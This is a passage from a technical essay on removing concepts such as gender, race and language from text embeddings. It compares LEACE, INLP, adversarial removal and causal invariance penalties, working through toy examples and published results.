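The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the covariance. In new data from the same source, the group averages will differ slightly by chance. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, fitted LEACE on part of each of six document collections and trained new linear probes on the rest. They measured how often a probe ranks a document from one group above a document from another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LEACE reduced the scores from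 almost exactly 1 to between 0.58 and 0.66, still above chance. If the new data come from a different population, there is no guarantee at all.

The guarantee holds for only one layer at a time. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn any remaining nonlinear traces of the concept into a form that a linear probe can use. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the altered representations to the second layer, fit it again there, and repeat this through the last layer.

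Finally, the guarantee covers all the examples together, but not necessarily those with the same task label. On the biographies, LEACE lowered BERT's occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the last layer, which classifies occupation, to the projected representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The gap may have widened again because it compares men and women within an occupation, where gender may still be readable.

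### A present use: comparing documents

Projection works well today for searching and sorting collections of documents. An embedding model encodes each document as a single representation, and a program treats two documents as similar if the dot product of their representations is large. But the representations also encode properties such as language and source. If somebody embeds American senators' tweets together with summaries of bills and groups them by similarity, many groups contain mostly tweets or mostly summaries, whatever the topic.

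Suppose that content contributes 0.6 to the dot product of two matching documents and 0.3 to that of two unrelated ones, and that a shared language adds 0.2 while a different language subtracts 0.2. A German summary of a court case then scores 0.4 with the Italian summary of the same case and 0.5 with a German summary of an unrelated case, so a search returns the wrong document. Deleting the language direction changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.3.

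Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested this on summaries of Swiss court decisions, using LEACE to remove information about language from the embeddings. With the embedding model E5-large, the matching summary came first in 82.6% of searches between German and Italian, up from 17.5%, and in 98.3% of searches between French and Italian, up from 83.1%. Removing information about a text's source also improved the grouping of newspaper articles, bills and executive orders by topic for all ten embedding models tested. They then applied maps fitted on one collection to unrelated legal and news benchmarks and found no loss of performance.

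The Swiss summaries resemble the balanced toy example because the same decisions appear in each language. Language should therefore be almost uncorrelated with content, and deleting it should remove little that the search needs. A similarity search also uses only dot products, so nonlinear traces of the language have little effect on it. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe could still identify the language of the summaries, scoring 0.92 on Kiepura and colleagues' scale. Yet with a smaller E5 model, the share of searches that returned the match among the first ten results rose from 49.2% to 96.9%.

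LEACE needs a label for every document, and enough documents with each label. It didn't help Fan and colleagues with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a few articles. For unlabelled documents, Kiepura and colleagues tried clustering the embeddings and using the clusters as labels. On the Swiss summaries in three languages, this worked as well as using the true language labels. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, embedded with a model called MiniLM, the clusters didn't correspond to the sources, and a linear probe could still identify the source with a score of 0.95.

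## Why does it matter whether a concept can be changed in the input?

The Swiss court summaries come in several languages, so comparing two versions of the same decision shows how language affects a representation. The same comparison can't be made for the race of a tweet's author, because there is no second version of the tweet by an author of another race. Kumar and colleagues think that whether a concept can be changed in the input largely decides how hard it is to remove. Where someone can simulate the removal in the input, as with tabular data or simple concepts, they accept that data augmentation or gradient regularisation can work. Removal is harder when a change in the concept "cannot be propagated via change in input tokens", which are the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. They put most sensitive or spurious concepts in this harder group.

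Kumar and colleagues make this claim in a few sentences while reviewing earlier research, and none of their experiments tests augmentation or gradient regularisation. The claim is also limited, since the two methods can work only if the edits or masks are good enough. It doesn't extend to nullspace projection, the method for concepts that are harder to change in the input. They prove that nullspace projection can damage a model because a probe may use task features as well as the concept.

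### From the concept to the representation

A concept c reaches the representation in two steps. It affects the text x that somebody writes, and the encoder h then turns the text into numbers:

c → x → z = h(x)

The second step is a computer program, so we can run it on any text we like. The first step happens in the world, through an author's upbringing, habits and interests, and we can't rerun it. To find the concept-causal features we need both. If text varied smoothly, the chain rule would give

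dz/dc = (∂h/∂x)(dx/dc)

We can calculate ∂h/∂x from the encoder, but somebody has to supply dx/dc, which describes how the input changes with the concept. A mask is a rough version of dx/dc because it marks which inputs the concept affects. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an editor supplies an edited copy of the input, x′, and the effect on the representation is h(x′) − h(x).

In tabular data, dx/dc is 1 in the concept's own column and 0 in the others, provided we don't want the other columns to change with it. Sentence length was just as easy to change in Kumar and colleagues' artificial data.

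Removing negation from an input takes more care. In the natural language inference experiments, the concept is the presence of words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". A program can find and delete these words, but deleting "never" from "The shop never opened" reverses the meaning and may change the correct label. A person could instead write "The shop stayed shut", which removes the negation word and keeps the label.

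In two of the other datasets, the concept is a fact about the tweet's author. In one, the concept is the author's gender, and the task is to predict whether the tweet mentions another user. In the other, it is the author's race, and the task is to predict sentiment. A tweet like "home at last, so tired" contains no word that stands for either concept. Over thousands of tweets, gender might show in spelling, slang, choice of subject, or how often people mention other users. But the main task is to predict those mentions, so an edit that added or removed them would change the label too.

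Dialect is easier to change in a text than the author's race or gender, but swapping words from a list isn't enough. In African-American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, so a faithful translation has to change the grammar too.

### What an edit supplies that a label does not

If we can change a concept in the input, we can make counterfactual pairs, whose two texts differ only in what the concept changes. With labels alone, we can compare groups of texts, but those groups also differ in everything that correlates with the concept.

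Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, (m, p), where m is the task label and p is the concept label. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and they agree in 90% of examples. Editing the concept from −1 to +1 turns (1, −1) into (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (−1, 1). In both cases, the edit adds (0, 2).

If we had only labels, we could compare the averages of the two groups instead. When p is 1, m is 1 nine times out of ten, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The group averages are therefore (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), and they differ by (1.6, 2). This direction tilts towards the task because the task label helps predict the concept label.

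The table shows what happens when we project out each direction.

| Original (m, p) | Share of examples | After deleting (0, 2) | After deleting (1.6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | (1, 0) | (0.12, −0.10) |
| (1, −1) | 5% | (1, 0) | (1.10, −0.88) |
| (−1, 1) | 5% | (−1, 0) | (−1.10, 0.88) |
| (−1, −1) | 45% | (−1, 0) | (−0.12, 0.10) |

Deleting the edit direction has no effect on a clean classifier that reads only the first number. If we delete the group-mean direction instead, the classifier computes 0.61m − 0.49p in terms of the original numbers, so for m = 1 its input is 0.12 if p is 1 and 1.10 if p is −1. Its ΔProb rises from zero to 0.22, which means it now depends on a concept that previously had no effect on it. It still gets the sign right in all four cases, but its scores for the most common cases are so close to zero that a little noise could reverse them.

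Retraining the classifier can't repair this, because the four points now lie on a single line and all that remains of each is a multiple of m − 0.8p. A different projection aimed at linear guardedness wouldn't help either, since any linear map that achieves it has to send the difference between the group averages to zero. Choosing by probe accuracy would also lead to the wrong deletion. After we delete (0, 2), a probe can still predict the concept with 90% accuracy from the task number, whereas after we delete (1.6, 2), a probe trained with a convex loss learns nothing. A better check, from Kumar and colleagues, is that a removal method should never turn a clean classifier into one that uses the concept. Deleting (0, 2) passes this check and deleting (1.6, 2) fails it.

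More labelled examples wouldn't help either. Suppose instead that the concept influences the first number, so that editing p from −1 to +1 also changes the first number from −1 to +1 in 80% of examples. In the remaining 20%, the first number stays the same, at +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half. The two numbers would still agree 90% of the time, and the labelled data would look the same as before. But the average effect of an edit would be (1.6, 2), and a classifier that used the first number would be relying on a concept-causal feature. We need either an edit or a causal assumption to tell the two situations apart.

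Statisticians write P(x | c) for the texts we find with concept value c, and P(x | do(c)) for the texts we would get by setting the concept to c. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma assume that the second is available, for example by rotating images or rewriting text with a language model. They show that this makes it possible to calculate the concept's effect on the label if the label depends only on the text, as when annotators judge a tweet's sentiment by reading it:

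P(y | do(c)) = Σₓ P(y | x) P(x | do(c))

We get the first factor from ordinary labelled data and the second from edits to the input. The formula works even if something unobserved has made the concept and the label correlate.

Matched pairs give even more information than two edited collections. Suppose a classifier labels half of the biographies as surgeons when they all describe men, and the other half when they all describe women. The totals match, but every individual's prediction changes. As Veitch and colleagues point out, counterfactual invariance is a condition on each individual example, so equal distributions don't guarantee it.

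### When only some of the words can be changed

Gender in biographies falls between the easy and the hard case, because some of the words that express it are obvious. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "he", "hers" and "Mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that knowing someone's occupation wouldn't help and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier based on word counts was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%.

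That balance matters for interpreting the result because *TaCo* (2023) reports that, in the full set of biographies, occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. A model that identified every occupation correctly would therefore reveal at least that much about gender, however carefully someone had edited the text.

The gender network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". An editor could also delete these, but many other words had weaker correlations with gender, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting all of them was not feasible. They compared the problem to blind orchestra auditions, where a curtain hides the player but the sound of shoes on the floor can still reveal that she is a woman. Orchestras therefore also put down a carpet.

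They suggest that the remaining differences may arise because men and women describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same occupation. In the second case, a word that predicts gender also describes the person's work. Deleting that word because more women than men have the speciality would repeat the mistake of deleting the direction (1.6, 2).

Deleting a word from the training data doesn't teach a model to ignore it. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their occupation network on biographies without gender words, then tested it on the complete biographies. It gave *more* weight to "she" than a network trained with the word included. They attribute this to the network's initial word embeddings, which let it learn about words missing from its training data, presumably through similar words like "women". Training on pairs of biographies that differed only in "he"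 and "she" would have penalised the network for relying on "she".

The deletions narrowed the gap between how often the classifiers correctly identified men's and women's occupations, and left accuracy roughly unchanged. But the gap was still correlated with the share of women in each occupation. Across the three types of classifier, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.86 before the deletions and 0.71 to 0.74 after.

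*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) compares deletion with subsampling, which discards examples so that gender no longer correlates with the label, occupation. After deletion, a probe predicted gender from the model's representation with 68.8% accuracy, down from 90.7%. Subsampling removed less information about gender but reduced the bias in predictions more. The paper's explanation is that deletion removes the obvious signs of gender but the remaining signs still correlate with occupation, while subsampling removes that correlation.

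Subsampling can therefore break the correlation using only labels, even if we don't know which words express the concept. But it discards data. With 450 male surgeons, 450 female nurses, 50 female surgeons and 50 male nurses, we could keep only 50 from each group, or 200 of the 1,000 biographies. If κ were 1, we could keep none.

### Using causal assumptions instead of edits

Veitch and colleagues keep all the data and turn the patterns they expect of an invariant predictor into penalties. These compare predictions for different values of the concept, either within each label, when the label shapes the text, or across all examples, when the text produces the label.

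The second case needs a different comparison, as a small example shows. Suppose that reviews of books are cheerful, reviews of clothes are gloomy, and half of each are well written. Readers vote a review helpful if it is well written or about a book. A predictor that uses only the quality of the writing gives cheerful and gloomy reviews the same average prediction. Among the helpful reviews, however, half of the cheerful ones are well written and all of the gloomy ones are, because gloomy reviews are voted helpful only if they are well written. A penalty that compared cheerful and gloomy reviews with the same label would therefore push this predictor away from the right solution, even though it doesn't use tone.

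In the (m, p) example, the direction we find depends on which examples we compare. Among examples with m = 1, the averages of the two concept groups are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They differ by (0, 2), which is the edit direction, so we have found it without making an edit. Comparing all the examples gives (1.6, 2) instead. This supports the refinement of INLP by Ravfogel and colleagues, who trained each gender probe on a single occupation. But holding the task label fixed gives the edit direction here only because the groups then differ in nothing except the concept. If female surgeons had different specialities from male surgeons, the direction would include that difference too.

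Veitch and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy as the penalty, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. They applied it to BERT's predictions on several tasks. In the tasks based on Amazon reviews, they could also edit the text, which let them test whether the penalty had made the model less sensitive to the concept.

The first test used Amazon clothing reviews in which common words were replaced with artificial variants, such as "thexxxxx" for "the", that correlated with the rating. In this data, the rating shapes the text. When the penalty was applied within each label, switching the variants changed only 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best when it was applied across all examples. Applying the penalty across all examples could also make the predictions stable, but with a large loss of accuracy.

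In the second test, the concept was the sentiment of real reviews, and the edits swapped positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text produces the label. The other was to predict whether the shop had put the product in its "Clothing" category, where the type of product shapes the text. The penalty that matched the causal structure made BERT less sensitive to the swaps on both tasks, while the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive on the second task.

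The label and the sentiment agreed in 30% of the training examples. When they agreed in 80% of the test examples, the ordinary classifier of helpful reviews did worse than chance. The matching penalty improved accuracy on data with this changed correlation, but reduced it on data like the training set.

A third test, on negation words in MNLI, used no edits and measured only accuracy. The workers who wrote this dataset received a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit, so the label influenced the wording. Applying the penalty within each label greatly improved accuracy on the hardest combination of label and negation, while overall accuracy fell only slightly. Applying it across all examples gave no improvement. Setting the within-label penalty too high made BERT give the same answer for every example.

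These results are encouraging for people who have labels and no edits, but the right penalty depends on how the label and the text are causally related, which the text may not reveal. If a review's sentiment label is the star rating its author gave, the author's opinion shaped both the rating and the words. If annotators assigned the label after reading the review, the text determined the label. Two datasets of similar reviews could therefore need different penalties. Label edits avoid this problem because, as Kaushik and colleagues argue, an edit breaks the link between the label and a spurious feature whichever way the causation runs.

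Veitch and colleagues also assume that the concept has no connection, such as a shared cause, with the part of the text it doesn't affect. They acknowledge that their penalty removes too much information when this assumption is false, as it may be for gender and surgical speciality.

### Can race or gender vary on its own?

All of this assumes that a correct edit exists, even if nobody can write it. The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this assumption is mistaken for race. Her subject is discrimination by police and prosecutors. Courts and social scientists often define discrimination as treating two people differently when they differ only in race. They test for it with audit studies, such as the 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under typically Black or typically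 white names and counted the replies.

She argues that two people can't differ in race and in nothing else, which is a different objection from the practical one that nobody can change a person's race. If race were a trait like height, we could at least imagine such a pair. But she holds, with most scholars of the subject, that race is a social position that slavery, segregation and immigration law created over centuries. It affects a person's schooling and neighbourhood, and also how other people interpret them. On this view, an experimenter who changes a name changes only a sign of race. She accepts that audit studies provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because we share a moral conviction that people with the same credentials should get the same treatment, not because the studies isolate an effect of race.

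The same difficulty arises when a machine learning fairness method changes the race in somebody's record. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) sets out the objection that changing race without affecting any other variable doesn't fit a modern understanding of what race does. In the (m, p) example, an edit of (0, 2) changes the concept and holds the first number fixed, whereas an average edit of (1.6, 2) lets the first number change with the concept.

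Greiner and Rubin reply that audit studies change the employer's *perception* of race, which an experimenter can vary. Weinberger (2023) finds this too narrow, and argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that the experiments manipulate a signal of race, by changing the name to one the applicant would plausibly have had if they were of the other race. Changing the name is informative only if names signal race reliably, and Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among African-Americans but which people in their survey didn't identify as Black.

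Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The value people place on an original is a social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see what happens to the price. But we can describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though authenticity is more than the description. He argues that race can likewise be a social construction and still have effects that we can test through its signals. He agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that such a test can't tell us what race is or why discrimination is wrong.

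Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond to the view that the effect of race is the effect of perceiving it. They cite studies in which typically Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records, and one in which people were more likely to regard a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. A researcher who controls for class or criminal record must therefore decide whether beliefs about them are part of perceiving race or separate from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to openly defend their assumptions about what race is and what counts as fair treatment given what it is, but they don't say that tests of discrimination are impossible.

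Even changing a pronoun can require a decision about what else to keep fixed. Weinberger discusses a legal argument about a man fired for being married to a man. He would have kept the job if he had been a woman married to a man, which suggests discrimination by sex, but not if he had been a woman married to a woman, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Weinberger accepts that facts about the individual can't settle which comparison to use. An editor faces the same choice with the sentence "He lives with his husband". Changing it to "She lives with her husband" keeps the spouse's sex but changes the couple's orientation, while "She lives with her wife" does the reverse.

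The reply about signals seems stronger for a text classifier than for an employer, because the classifier's only input is the text. We can also examine what the signal does inside the classifier more directly than we can inspect an employer's beliefs. If the encoder represents "pushed" differently after the name changes, that difference is part of h(x′) − h(x), and the definition of a concept-causal feature already includes it.

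But someone still has to decide which words belong to the concept. Changing only the name on a résumé tests whether the model treats equal credentials equally. Changing the school as well, because segregation affects which schools people attend, tests whether the model relies on a broader version of the concept. A language model could write either version fluently, but choosing between them requires a view about what the classifier should ignore.

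## What goes wrong when a probe stands in for an edit?

Without edits, nullspace projection relies on a probe to find the concept's direction. This is safe only if the probe uses nothing else in the representation. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can put weight on task features even when those features don't improve its accuracy, and that deleting such a probe's direction damages the model. They also show that adversarial removal, which trains an encoder and a probe against each other, can fail for a related reason.

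### Assumptions that favour the probe

Researchers already expected a probe to use any correlated feature that makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues asked whether a probe would stay clean without that incentive. They assume a frozen encoder and three further conditions:

1. The representation has separate blocks, z = [zₘ, zₚ]. All the task features are in zₘ and all the concept-causal features are in zₚ.
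2. A linear probe that reads only zₚ can predict the concept label correctly for every training example.
3. On the examples closest to that probe's decision boundary, a linear probe that reads only zₘ could predict the concept label too.

Separate blocks mean a clean deletion is possible, and perfect prediction from zₚ means the task features can't add any accuracy. Only the last condition involves a correlation between task and concept, and it covers just a few examples.

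Those few examples matter because of how the probe chooses its boundary. A linear probe with weights w places an example with label y (+1 or −1) at a distance of

y(w·z)/‖w‖

from the boundary, where a negative distance means a mistake. The smallest of these distances is the margin, and the examples at that distance are the margin points. Many boundaries may separate men from women perfectly, and a maximum-margin classifier picks the one with the widest margin. Support vector machines, the usual probes in INLP, work on this principle. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training goes on forever.

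### Why the widest margin uses task features

Suppose the encoder produces an occupation number m and a gender number p, and the few biographies that break the correlation happen to have a strong gender signal. The table gives each group's distance from the boundary for three gender probes, with weights listed as (occupation, gender).

| Biographies | (m, p) | Probe (0, 1) | Probe (0.6, 0.8) | Probe (0.71, 0.71) |
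|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 male surgeons | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| 450 female nurses | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| 50 female surgeons | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.8 | 1.41 |
| 50 male nurses | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.8 | 1.41 |

All three probes are 100% accurate. The clean probe, (0, 1), has a margin of 1, which is the distance from its boundary to the closest people, the male surgeons and female nurses. Among those 900 people, occupation also identifies gender, so adding some weight on occupation moves them away from the boundary. It moves the other 100 closer, but they started farther away. The probe that weights occupation and gender equally has the widest margin.

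The general proof uses the same trade. Take the clean probe with the widest margin, w·zₚ, and scale it so that its margin points have a score of 1 in favour of the correct label. Then tilt it towards the task features:

α(w·zₚ) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)(ε·zₘ)

Here α is between 0 and 1, and ε is a direction of length 1 in which the task features give the correct concept label for every margin point. The third condition guarantees that such a direction exists. The tilted probe's weights have the same overall length as w, so we can compare the scores directly. At a margin point, the score is now

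α + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)β

where β is the positive contribution of the task features. With α = 0.995, the probe gives up 0.005 of its score and gains about 0.1‖w‖β. The smaller the tilt, the better this exchange becomes, and the score exceeds 1 whenever

α > (1 − ‖w‖²β²)/(1 + ‖w‖²β²)

The right-hand side is always below 1, so some tilt satisfies the condition. All other examples started with scores above 1, and a small enough tilt keeps them above 1. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin than the best clean one, so maximum-margin training will never return a clean probe. Kumar and colleagues call this Lemma 3.1.

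The third condition can arise just because one group is larger than the other. If 900 biographies fit the correlation and 100 break it, the one with the faintest gender signal will usually be among the 900.

When the concept has a single feature, Kumar and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The condition fails in the (m, p) example of the previous section. Every gender number there is +1 or −1, so all the examples are margin points. The task number gives the wrong concept label for 10% of them, so a maximum-margin probe gives it no weight. In practice, training stops before a probe reaches the maximum-margin solution. For a logistic probe with a large weight b on the concept, the loss is lowest when the weight on the task is about ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.1. As training continues, b keeps growing and the task weight has less effect on the probe's direction, but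 a probe that stops at b = 5 still points in the direction (1.1, 5).

### What the projection does

In the example in the table, INLP deletes the direction (0.71, 0.71). Male surgeons and female nurses move to (0, 0), female surgeons to (2, −2), and male nurses to (−2, 2). The occupation classifier with weights (1, 0) gave every surgeon a score of 1 before the deletion, but now gives male surgeons 0 and female surgeons 2. Its probability of "surgeon" is therefore 0.5 for the men and 0.88 for the women, which raises ΔProb from zero to 0.38. A male surgeon with a stronger gender signal, at (1, 3), would move to (−1, 1), and the classifier would label him a nurse.

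No later step can repair this, because 450 surgeons and 450 nurses are now at the same point. A new probe can still identify the gender of the other 100 people, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the only remaining direction.

Theorem 3.2 generalises both parts of this story. Write the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as ŵ = [ŵₘ, ŵₚ], and its score as s = ŵₘ·zₘ + ŵₚ·zₚ. One round of INLP turns the two blocks into

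zₘ − sŵₘ and zₚ − sŵₚ

Since s depends on both blocks, each block now contains some information from the other, so removing what is left of the concept will also remove more of the task information. If the probe uses only the task features, so that ŵₚ is zero, the projection damages them and leaves the concept unchanged. Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely, since the task features would have to predict the concept correctly for every example, and with a wider margin than any probe that uses the concept features could achieve.

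They argue that the damage is permanent because a projection has no inverse. A perfect deletion would also be irreversible, so the harm depends on which information the projection destroys. A real representation may carry the task in many numbers, so a retrained classifier could recover some of its accuracy from those the projection left intact.

The theorem also says what happens in the long run. By Pythagoras, each round shortens the representation:

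‖new z‖² = ‖z‖² − s²

If every round deletes a new direction in which z extends, z keeps getting shorter until nothing is left. Kumar and colleagues expected this in RoBERTa and BERT, but although z got shorter with each round, its length did not reach zero. They suggest that these encoders contain features unrelated to the concept, which don't help the probes predict it.

### Giving INLP a classifier that needs no correction

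The experiments do not rely on the theoretical assumptions. Because it is normally hard to tell whether INLP has deleted the right features, Kumar and colleagues tested it on classifiers with nothing to delete. They trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the concept, froze it and its encoder, and ran INLP using data in which the task and concept were correlated. A sound method should leave these classifiers unchanged.

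| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? | Negation words in the hypothesis | Hypotheses without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Tweets labelled as by white authors |
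| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Sentences of one length type |

The experiments on real data used 10,000 examples from each dataset and a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder, with a new linear probe trained before each projection. The synthetic dataset had 1,000 sentences of ten random words, some with the word "pad" added ten times. Its encoder summed the words' GloVe vectors.

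On MultiNLI, the main-task accuracy of the clean classifier fell to chance for every κ above 0.5. On both Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. On the synthetic text it fell to 50% for every κ, and fell faster when κ was higher. Correlation can't explain the drop at κ = 0.5, so the large number of deletions presumably caused it. Results with BERT in place of RoBERTa were similar.

The probes' accuracy explains the damage on the real datasets. Before any projection, a probe on the clean representation was right about 50% of the time when κ was 0.5, which suggests that the concept wasn't there. With higher κ, its accuracy rose in proportion, because it was using the task features. Someone who saw only that accuracy would conclude that the representation encoded the concept. INLP's usual stopping rule doesn't prevent the damage, because a probe continues to do better than a constant guess for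 as long as it can use the task features.

An alternative is to stop as soon as main-task accuracy starts to fall. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the synthetic text, where they could measure ΔProb. With κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh round. By then ΔProb was about 25%, although the classifier had not relied on sentence length at the start. Stopping at that point would therefore have left a classifier that still looked fairly accurate but had begun to use the concept, as the mixing result predicts.

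Retraining the main-task classifier after every projection reduced the harm, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on the synthetic text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, ΔProb was about 10% when accuracy first dropped.

In these experiments, each probe was trained on the whole dataset. Training each probe only on examples with a single task label, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggested, might have avoided much of the damage.

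Kumar and colleagues recommend this clean-classifier test as a sanity check for any removal method. The test can only expose failures, because a method that does nothing would pass. They therefore propose using it alongside the spuriousness score ψ, which can show whether a method helps a classifier that relies on the concept.

### Training an encoder against a probe

INLP leaves the encoder alone. Adversarial removal changes it, by training three components together: the encoder, a main-task classifier, and a probe called the adversary. The adversary tries to predict the concept from the representation. The encoder tries to help the main-task classifier and hinder the adversary, so it minimises

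main-task loss − adversary's loss

while the adversary minimises its own loss. In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation on unchanged, but when the training signal comes back from the adversary, it multiplies the signal by −λ. Adjustments that would help the adversary then become adjustments that hinder it. If all goes well, the adversary ends up guessing, and the concept appears to have gone.

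Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this appearance can be misleading. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets until the adversary's accuracy was around 50%. Then they froze each encoder and trained a new probe, the attacker, with the same architecture and training data as the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy (%).

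| Main task | Concept | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The attacker beat chance every time and did slightly better on new tweets, with 59.7% for race on the sentiment task. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task. Attackers could also recover the concepts from the training tweets, which counts against Elazar and Goldberg's suspicion that the encoder had memorised how to remove the concepts from those tweets. Rare words seem to have been part of the problem. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained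 rarer words than the others, and training may not have updated the representations of such words often enough to remove what they revealed.

These results can't be a side effect of task features, because Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that neither label helped predict the other. When they repeated the experiment with κ = 0.8, they still trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets so that it couldn't predict race by predicting sentiment. Kumar and colleagues instead object that the main-task classifier may not use a concept that the attacker can find.

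#### An adversary that can't tell the difference

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary failed to detect information that another probe could find. Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 shows that removal can fail even if the adversary makes the best possible predictions from its input. They again assume a frozen representation with separate blocks. Training chooses a linear combination of the representation's numbers, ζ, and both the main-task classifier and the adversary predict from the sign of ζ.

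Now suppose the biographies that break the correlation have a strong occupation signal. The table compares an encoder that drops gender with one that keeps it.

| Biographies | (m, p) | ζ = m | ζ = 0.8m + 0.6p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 male surgeons | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| 450 female nurses | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.4 |
| 50 female surgeons | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.8 |
| 50 male nurses | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.8 |

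Every ζ has the same sign under both encoders, so an adversary that answers "man" when ζ is positive is right 90% of the time with either one. Its accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the encoder that drops gender. The main task favours the encoder that keeps gender, because keeping it widens the occupation margin from 1 to 1.4. Yet that encoder clearly uses gender, since changing a male surgeon's gender number from 1 to −1 lowers ζ from 1.4 to 0.2 and the probability of "surgeon" from 0.80 to 0.55.

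The proof builds the second encoder with the same kind of tilt as before, but from the task towards the concept. The construction works because both encoders classify every example correctly on the main task, so their outputs must have the same sign on every example.

Training responds to the adversary's loss, though, not only its accuracy. The loss can change when gender enters ζ, because the adversary may become more confident. Kumar and colleagues prove that the encoder still benefits from keeping the concept if task and concept labels agree on the main task's margin points and adding the concept widens the main task's margin by more than it helps the adversary. These conditions are more demanding, and an adversary that could use more than one number might do better.

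#### Adversarial removal in practice

Kumar and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training on all four datasets. They tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2 and reported the one that removed the concept best without hurting the main task. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero at every κ. On the Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. On the synthetic text, ordinary training gave a score of zero, and adversarial training raised it when they had flipped 10% or 30% of the labels at random.

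The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling near κ. We should expect this even from perfect removal, because the task features alone predict the concept that well. But an encoder that has kept some of the concept can produce the same accuracy, as the example with ζ shows, so we can't tell from the adversary's accuracy during training whether the removal has worked.

Adversarial training also failed the clean-classifier test. The test started with classifiers trained on data with κ = 0.5, because training on a single value of the concept would have left out the groups needed to compute ψ. Once adversarial training began, the spuriousness score rose on both MultiNLI and the synthetic text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced ΔProb on the synthetic text, so some of the harm may depend on how the model is trained.

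The correlation between ψ and ΔProb that supports using ψ on real text was measured in these synthetic experiments with 10% of the labels flipped. It rose to 0.95 with 30% flipped, but judging by the p-values, each correlation was calculated from only about six points.

### What a drop in accuracy proves

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that the model was using the deleted property. Kumar and colleagues point out that, by this reasoning, their clean classifiers must have been using the concept. Their MultiNLI classifier would have been using negation words, since INLP reduced its accuracy to chance.

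Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and included two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, to see whether any deletion of that size would do as much harm. The second adds the property's true label back to the altered representation and retrains the last layer, to see whether the missing label accounts for the harm.

Neither control fully answers the objection. A random direction in 768 dimensions barely overlaps with the task direction, whereas a tilted probe points partly along it, so deleting the probe's direction would hurt a clean classifier more than deleting a random one. Adding the true label can also mislead. Suppose INLP has reduced a clean occupation classifier to chance and κ is 0.9. If we add the true gender, the retrained layer can guess occupation from it with 90% accuracy, so accuracy recovers although the original classifier never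 used gender. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion may remove unrelated properties for which the added label compensates. They also warn that the probes may use features that only correlate with the property, and advise caution about causal conclusions.

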